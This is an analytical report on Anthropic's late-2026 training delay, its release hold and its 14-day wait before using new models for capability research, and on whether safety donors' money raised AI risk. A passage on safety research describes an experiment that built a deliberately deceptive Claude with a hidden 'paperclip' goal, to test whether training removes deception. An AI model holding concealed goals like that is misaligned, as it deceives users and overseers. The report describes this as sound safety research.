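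Anthropic's smaller internal projects continue during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei concedes in the essay's notes that these projects will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic is training its most sensitive models on more isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than 100 others will follow, including several senior leaders.

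Anthropic has also put the general release of new frontier models on hold. Scripps News quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had led to "costly delays". The hold's start date is unclear, but the hold can't have covered Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

### What a slowdown costs

A release delay costs a lab money immediately, because customers who want the best model can go to a rival. It slows the lab's research less, since the lab still has the model. But the model loses value during the delay. If Anthropic had a lead of several months with Mythos in February, a four-month delay could have used up most of it.

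Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its slowdown, WPXI reported. This may be partly because a company that pauses training can still sell its existing products, and suffers only months later, when its next model comes out late. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds also had to buy the stock by that day's close, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the announcement.

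Working at a lower speed can set a lab back more than a short pause. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. With a fixed supply of computing power, that leaves about a sixth less for the monitored work (1 − 1/1.2). After 12 weeks, OpenAI would have lost as much of that work as in a two-week pause, and the loss would keep growing. It can buy more computers to make up the difference, but that costs money. By comparison, experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions.

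Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would give up nearly half of it. He has a point, particularly if METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

A six-week delay by Anthropic holds back the next advance by six weeks only if Anthropic is at least six weeks ahead of its nearest rival. If it is 13 weeks ahead, the advance comes six weeks later and Anthropic still gets there first. If it is only four weeks ahead, the advance comes four weeks later and Anthropic loses the lead to its rival. If it is behind, the frontier does not slow at all. Anthropic's leads have usually been small, so the delay by itself probably gives the world less than six extra weeks.

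### The 14-day wait

Amodei's other step concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. In the strong sense of the term, they do this without human involvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier labs to wait 60 to 90 days after a significant advance and to let a government agency extend that period. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

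How much time a lab loses depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one. If research goes m times as fast with the new model, and the lab has to wait W days before using it, the lab loses

W × (1 − 1/m)

days. It does not lose the whole period, because it can keep working with the old model.

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
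|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

Anthropic will therefore lose very little from its trial unless its new models are far better researchers than the ones before them. A wait would matter much more if models could quickly build their own successors. If each model took a week to build the next, a lab could go through 52 generations in a year, but only about 17 with a 14-day wait after each one, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. People would also have time to study each model before it helped build another.

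The trial is weak because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. If it still counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as alignment work, as it did in 2023, it could use a new model to improve that commercially valuable technique from the first day.

### What critics think of it

Some safety groups had turned against Anthropic before Amodei announced the delay. According to Nolan, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement in November declaring that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Days later, on 19 November, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters as its shares began trading, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, spoke at the protest. Several prominent safety researchers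 have also broken with the company in recent months, and some argue that it has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

Amodei partly agrees with the protesters. He calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". But he proposes to slow the process with waiting periods, and after waiting 90 days a lab could use its new model to build a better one. Slowing the process gives people little reason to feel safer if they think nobody can yet control it.

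Other critics think the plan serves Anthropic's interests. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, wrote that established labs could afford the lawyers, help write the rules and then shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei's long discussion of aligning AI never addressed how to align the officials who would control it. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. But the rules would cover a new lab trying to reach the frontier, which would have far less money than Anthropic to pay for audits and delays.

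Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. It also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its stock market filing of 26 October, which said the company had recently postponed pretraining a new model for more than a month and listed safety measures among the risks to its business. The earlier disclosure makes the November announcement look like publicity, but it also makes the delay more believable. A company selling shares has no obvious reason to invent a delay that could deter buyers, and could get into legal trouble for doing so.

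Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with the essay. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been showing congressional offices. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered that the ideas in Amodei's first essay were too new to include and that the company would revise the part on state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the government must be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it later. He thought Anthropic was putting its business first. Six weeks after the leak,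 Amodei called for a federal law that would let states pass stricter rules. This was closer to what the critics wanted, but he did not name a specific bill.

The most practical objection is that rivals have not slowed down. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and one of its executives said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Amodei's main argument for a law is that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But Congress has not passed such a law, and until it does, Google can use Anthropic's delay to catch up or pull ahead.

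### Why Amodei rejects a full stop

Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Only the first of these reasons depends on other countries. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if everyone who mattered joined it. If he would still refuse, his case against pausing rests on AI's benefits and his confidence in safety. Mowshowitz also says Amodei does not explain why he expects to notice in time if he is wrong. Amodei's promise to stop is much vaguer than the one Anthropic removed in February, which at least named tests that would trigger a pause.

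The worry about China deserves more weight, since Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would set American labs back 45 days per generation. If Chinese labs kept their pace, a six-month lead would be gone after four generations. But Chinese labs might slow down too, because any that learn from American models would get them later. Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

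### What to check in early 2027

Anthropic will have kept its promise on pretraining if it starts no earlier than January and has used the wait to improve security and alignment. An evaluator inside the company could confirm the start date, and Anthropic could state it in its filings to investors. If Anthropic only announces in January that it is satisfied, outsiders won't know what it did during the wait.

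The hold on releases is easier to monitor, because a general release is public. Before Anthropic ends the hold, it should publish evidence that it has become better at detecting misuse. OpenAI offered similar evidence for Astra, which refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden hacking help in the company's tests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model.

To verify the 14-day wait, an independent party would need to see when Anthropic finished training each model and what work the model did over the next two weeks. The evaluators that both companies have promised to admit could check this if they had the same access as employees. Mowshowitz says they don't yet, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. If Anthropic still withholds these records in early 2027, the public will have to rely on the company's own claim that it waited.

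OpenAI has promised less. It expects to have to "hit pause" again, so it can be judged on whether it announces its next pause and restart when they happen, and on whether METR and Redwood can confirm that it fixed the flaws they found. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every other frontier lab to make the same commitment. They set no threshold or date, so OpenAI could hardly break that promise by early 2027.

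## Did safety donors' money raise or lower the risk?

People who feared AI supplied a little of DeepMind's early money, a large part of OpenAI's and most of Anthropic's.

| Funder | Lab | Sum | Share | Rights obtained | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | DeepMind, second and third rounds | Not public | About 1% of the company | None known beyond a small shareholder's | Says he invested so that he could be around and talk to people |
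| Elon Musk | OpenAI, its first years | About $38 million | Over a quarter of donations up to 2019 | Board seat until 2018 | Accused OpenAI of "stealing a charity"; sued and lost |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million over three years | 35% of spending in 2017, 19% in 2018 | One board seat, apparently with no right to name a successor | Karnofsky in 2023: apparently one of its better grants |
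| Jaan Tallinn | Anthropic, 2021–22 | About $60 million (Forbes estimate) | At most 9% of the two rounds | Refused a board seat and argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser | Influence failed, but he still defends investing |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Anthropic, 2021 | Not public | Part of a $124 million round | Non-voting observer on the board | Invested for safety; wants every frontier lab to slow down |
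| FTX | Anthropic, 2022 | About $500 million | 86% of the round | Shares without votes | None; its bankruptcy managers sold the shares |

None of these funders is known to have obtained a veto or a written limit on what a lab could train. The strongest right any of them received was a board seat, and the last of the safety movement's board seats listed in the table ended when Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in 2024.

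The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors might have preserved some of the effective altruism movement's influence. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported in 2023 that at least two of the trust's members had ties to the movement, but that the trust could not dismiss the chief executive. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which he thinks looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety.

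### More labs and a faster race

In 2025 a critic argued in an online post that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists", who sped up AI and gave flawed safety reasons for it. The critic thinks the safety movement has made the same mistake three times. Founders who talk about safety raise money and recruit staff from people who worry about AI. Their lab then comes to depend on a large technology company for computing power, and the backers lose trust in it and support new founders who promise to do better. Distrust of DeepMind under Google helped produce OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI produced Anthropic.

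The critic's case starts before Anthropic existed. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020, he and several future Anthropic co-founders published a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. According to Karen Hao's reporting, DeepMind put more resources into such models because of GPT-3, and researchers at Google and Meta asked their bosses for the resources to follow OpenAI. The critic guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed.

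Hao's reporting gives this guess some support. Jeff Dean could not persuade Google's leaders to pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them, and a Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have paid for such an unproven idea. But Google had invented the design the GPT models are based on, and at least two other companies had chatbots by late 2022. Nobody can find out when Google would have acted without OpenAI.

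Even if OpenAI brought ChatGPT forward by years, its safety-minded donors caused only part of that. Open Philanthropy's grant probably added weeks or a few months of spending, and Microsoft paid for much of what came later. Anthropic's first two rounds raised $704 million, about half of one per cent of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz says the company had raised before its listing. That early money still mattered far more than its share suggests, because Anthropic had to survive its first two years before it could raise the rest. Tallinn argues that others would have invested instead, which is plausible for the first round but much less so for FTX's.

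Paul Christiano has defended early acceleration on different grounds, citing a "hardware overhang". If labs build AI slowly while chips keep improving, a lab that later scales up can use a lot of hardware at once, and its models may improve too suddenly for anyone to adapt. Spending more on AI earlier makes that jump smaller. In hindsight, Christiano thought this effect had been real, and he guessed that it was worth more than all the extra safety work people would have done if AI had progressed more slowly five years before.

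The 2025 critic replied that using more chips also causes companies to make more of them. Microsoft built new data centres for OpenAI, and Nvidia expanded production. This is a good objection, since AI companies now order enormous amounts of hardware. Anthropic alone has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing. The critic also pointed out that anyone who wanted to race could use Christiano's argument to justify it.

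### Talent and reputation

Safety donors may have affected the labs more through the people who followed them than through the money. In a 2023 online discussion, one participant defended the OpenAI grant as quite likely Open Philanthropy's best. The same participant estimated that people with effective altruist motives working at OpenAI had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by six months to three years, and called the effect of the money tiny by comparison.

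The defender had earlier proposed a hypothetical trade in which the grant sped up the race by 0.001 per cent but made OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment. Another participant leaned towards thinking a 0.1 per cent speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus did good, but was very unsure. Over ten years, 0.001 per cent is about 53 minutes and 0.1 per cent is less than four days. Six months is 5 per cent, or 5,000 times the speed-up in the hypothetical trade. If the estimate for talent is even roughly right, the hypothetical trade leaves out most of what mattered.

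The defender thought that most of these people would have worked at OpenAI without the grant, and that their influence and safety work probably made up for the harm. Nobody has shown how to calculate a figure such as six months, so the estimate is only a guess. There is much better evidence that the labs recruited heavily from the movement. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. The 2025 critic complained that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, was still recommending jobs at Anthropic.

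In 2021 a few dozen good researchers were probably worth more to Anthropic than another $10 million, so Tallinn's endorsement, which could help attract them, may have mattered more than his money. If those researchers had all refused to join, the company could have hired other engineers, but it would have started more slowly and perhaps cared less about safety.

The movement's approval may also have reassured people outside it. In Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024), leaders of the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network explained why they had bought shares in Anthropic, which they described as "recognized for its commitment to transparency, accountability and safety". Benjamin Hoffman had warned of a similar effect from Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. But the two foundations could have based their opinion on Anthropic's conduct and legal structure, without knowing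 who its first backers were.

### Friends, employers and donors

A movement that finances a company also makes it harder for its members to criticise that company. Karnofsky, who ran the movement's largest grantmaker, is married to Anthropic's president and now works at Anthropic. In an openly hostile piece, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) cites a New York Times finding that Dario Amodei's involvement with effective altruism goes back to 2008. Amodei said in 2023 that he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it".

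The listing has added a financial reason to stay on good terms. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion across all causes since 2014, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. Anthropic's employees may have pledged nearly three times as much. The director of a charity for wild animals said that anyone who could get a newly rich employee's phone number would be "knocking down their door", and that his own group had tried to be gentle and respectful. Groups working on AI safety hope for the same donors, but unlike his charity, they often have reason to criticise AI labs.

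These conflicts of interest have not silenced everyone. The Center for AI Safety organised its statement against Anthropic just before the listing, when a safety charity had most to lose by doing so. But outsiders can't observe criticism that somebody decided not to publish, so it is reasonable to suspect that the conflicts have some effect. One way to test this would be to compare what safety groups say about Anthropic with how much money each expects from its shareholders, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

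### Safety research and laws

The best argument that the money lowered the risk is that it paid for research that safety-minded people could not have done elsewhere. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 experiment in which Evan Hubinger planned to build a deceptive version of Claude, with one goal its user knew about and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to see whether reinforcement learning from human feedback would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan warned him not to assume the answer, because training might remove a simple deception if it was inefficient. Hubinger replied that if it did, he could not be sure he had tried hard enough to make the model deceptive.

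An experiment like this needs a model that can deceive someone and builders willing to let researchers retrain it. It does not obviously need the best model in the world. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about deception, Anthropic's first investors bought less useful safety research than they hoped for. The 2025 critic goes further and sees no breakthrough in Anthropic's safety work that could justify the acceleration. That claim is hard to judge until researchers know which methods will work on much stronger systems.

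Anthropic's influence on rules is easier to trace. Other companies published safety frameworks after it did, and California's SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory. But the critic points out that Anthropic opposed the original version of SB 1047, an earlier and stronger California bill. That version would have let the state sue a company over inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic wanted the state to rely on penalties after a catastrophe, and objected to creating a new agency to enforce the rules. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic gave it lukewarm support, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which passed a year later, was closer to what Anthropic had wanted.

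A defender could say that the lighter law was the only one that could pass. Anthropic has also funded advocacy that could work against its own interests. When it announced a donation to Public First Action, it said the group would campaign for transparency about AI models and oppose overriding state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. But Anthropic's own draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, would have overridden some state safety rules. Mowshowitz, who follows AI legislation closely, thought the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing". Anthropic has probably made some regulation of AI more likely and strict regulation less likely, and whether this lowers the risk depends on how strict the rules need to be.

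### Money pledged and money paid

Anthropic's listing has given the defenders a new argument, because its shareholders have promised to give away very large sums. The estimates below come from the Associated Press story and UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

| Promise | Estimated value | Progress by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
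| The seven co-founders' pledges of 80% of their equity | $112 billion at the $83 offer price | They can revoke the pledges; total gifts so far not public |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company's shares | About $80 billion at $95 a share | $200 million committed to studying AI's effects on workers |
| Employees' pledges | About $23 billion | Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
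| Anthropic's matching of those pledges | About $53 billion | Depends on employees keeping their pledges |

Anthropic said in October that the promises together covered roughly 20 per cent of its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Those shares would be worth about $300 billion at the offer price. By comparison, the company had just given $50 million to the city of San Francisco, and in June it promised $10,000 each to at least 400 organisations, about $4 million in total, as part of a fellowship programme, Fortune (2026) reported.

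Anthropic matches longer-serving employees' gifts three to one and newer employees' gifts one to one. About half of its staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’*. The company has set aside more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September. Employees choose the charities, and many may first put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which they can recommend grants later. A charity could therefore receive a gift long after the employee makes it.

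Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* explains that Anthropic planned the Public Benefit Fund as a company it would own outright, not a charity, and had not said who would run it or when it would distribute money. Anthropic says the fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political donations. The board may add another 2 per cent of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by half, so the first addition could come at $124.50 a share.

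OpenAI's foundation is in some ways a firmer arrangement, because it already owns its shares and no founder can withdraw them. Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, put the foundation's future stake at more than $100 billion and announced $50 million in grants, or 0.05% of that stake, for AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly a quarter of OpenAI's donations up to 2019 but has no say over this money.

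These valuations can change quickly. Nolan wrote on 28 November that Anthropic's value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, the founders' pledges would be worth about $75 billion. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI's donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones did.

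### Can later giving make up for lost time?

Defenders of the early investments who argue that Tallinn didn't accelerate AI, because Anthropic would have raised the same money without him, can't also count the founders' $112 billion as a benefit of his investment. On that argument, the founders would probably have become rich anyway and could have made the same pledges. Tallinn's own gains are different, because an ordinary investor in his place would probably not have given them to AI safety.

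Donors would also have to spend the money on reducing AI risk for it to have that effect. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of it would go to effective altruist organisations and AI safety research. But effective altruists also support work on poverty and animal welfare, and Anthropic has so far directed its own fund towards workers. These may be excellent uses of the money without making AI safer.

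An invented example shows when safety spending could make up for acceleration. Suppose researchers would have had ten years to prepare for dangerous AI, and early funding cut this to nine. Profits from the same funding then pay for twice as many researchers in the last three years. If doubling the staff multiplies their useful work by k, they get through

6 + 3k

years' worth of work at the old rate. This exceeds the original ten only if k is more than 4/3, so doubling the staff must raise output by more than a third. That seems achievable. But if the money arrives in time for only the last year, the total is 8 + k, and even a full doubling of output merely breaks even.

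Timing is therefore critical, and it looks bad. Many employees cannot give away most of their shares before spring 2027, and Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Extra researchers need training, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Legislatures are also slow, and donors can do little to speed them up.

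The money for these gifts also depends on how Anthropic does in the AI race. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In the same filing, Anthropic acknowledged that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). If the plan succeeds, Anthropic's shareholders will have more money for safety but less time to spend it.

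### How opinion has moved

Many people who once supported Anthropic now doubt it. In 2021 respected figures in AI safety encouraged engineers to apply there. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, the head of its safeguards research team, left and wrote in a letter that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* presented this as a sign that the company had drifted from its principles. Sharma said he had seen the same problem in himself and in society, so his letter criticizes Anthropic less harshly than the headline suggests.

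By November the criticism was much harsher. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed." They may think this because they expect Anthropic to build the first system capable of causing a catastrophe, rather than because they consider it the most careless lab. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision and was still trying to make companies compete on safety.

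Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety researchers on the question, and people who resign or protest get more attention than those who stay. Some critics also object to recent decisions, such as the removal of the pause pledge, which the investors of 2021 could not easily have foreseen. The critics' anger is good evidence that the movement has lost confidence in Anthropic, but weak evidence about whether the company's early funding raised the risk.

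Much of the disagreement stems from different views of how hard it is to make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods. On that view, donors who helped a careful lab get to the frontier may well have lowered the risk, even if they also sped up the race. Someone who thinks the problems are far too hard for those methods will care much more about the time lost to a faster race. The two could disagree about the donors even if they accepted every figure in the funding table.

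The AI safety movement can no longer undo the help it gave Anthropic. In 2021 the company would have struggled to recruit its first staff if AI safety researchers had refused to work there. In November 2026 they opposed it through the coalition's statement, whose signatories included Nobel laureates, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reported. Anthropic still raised $81 billion the next day.
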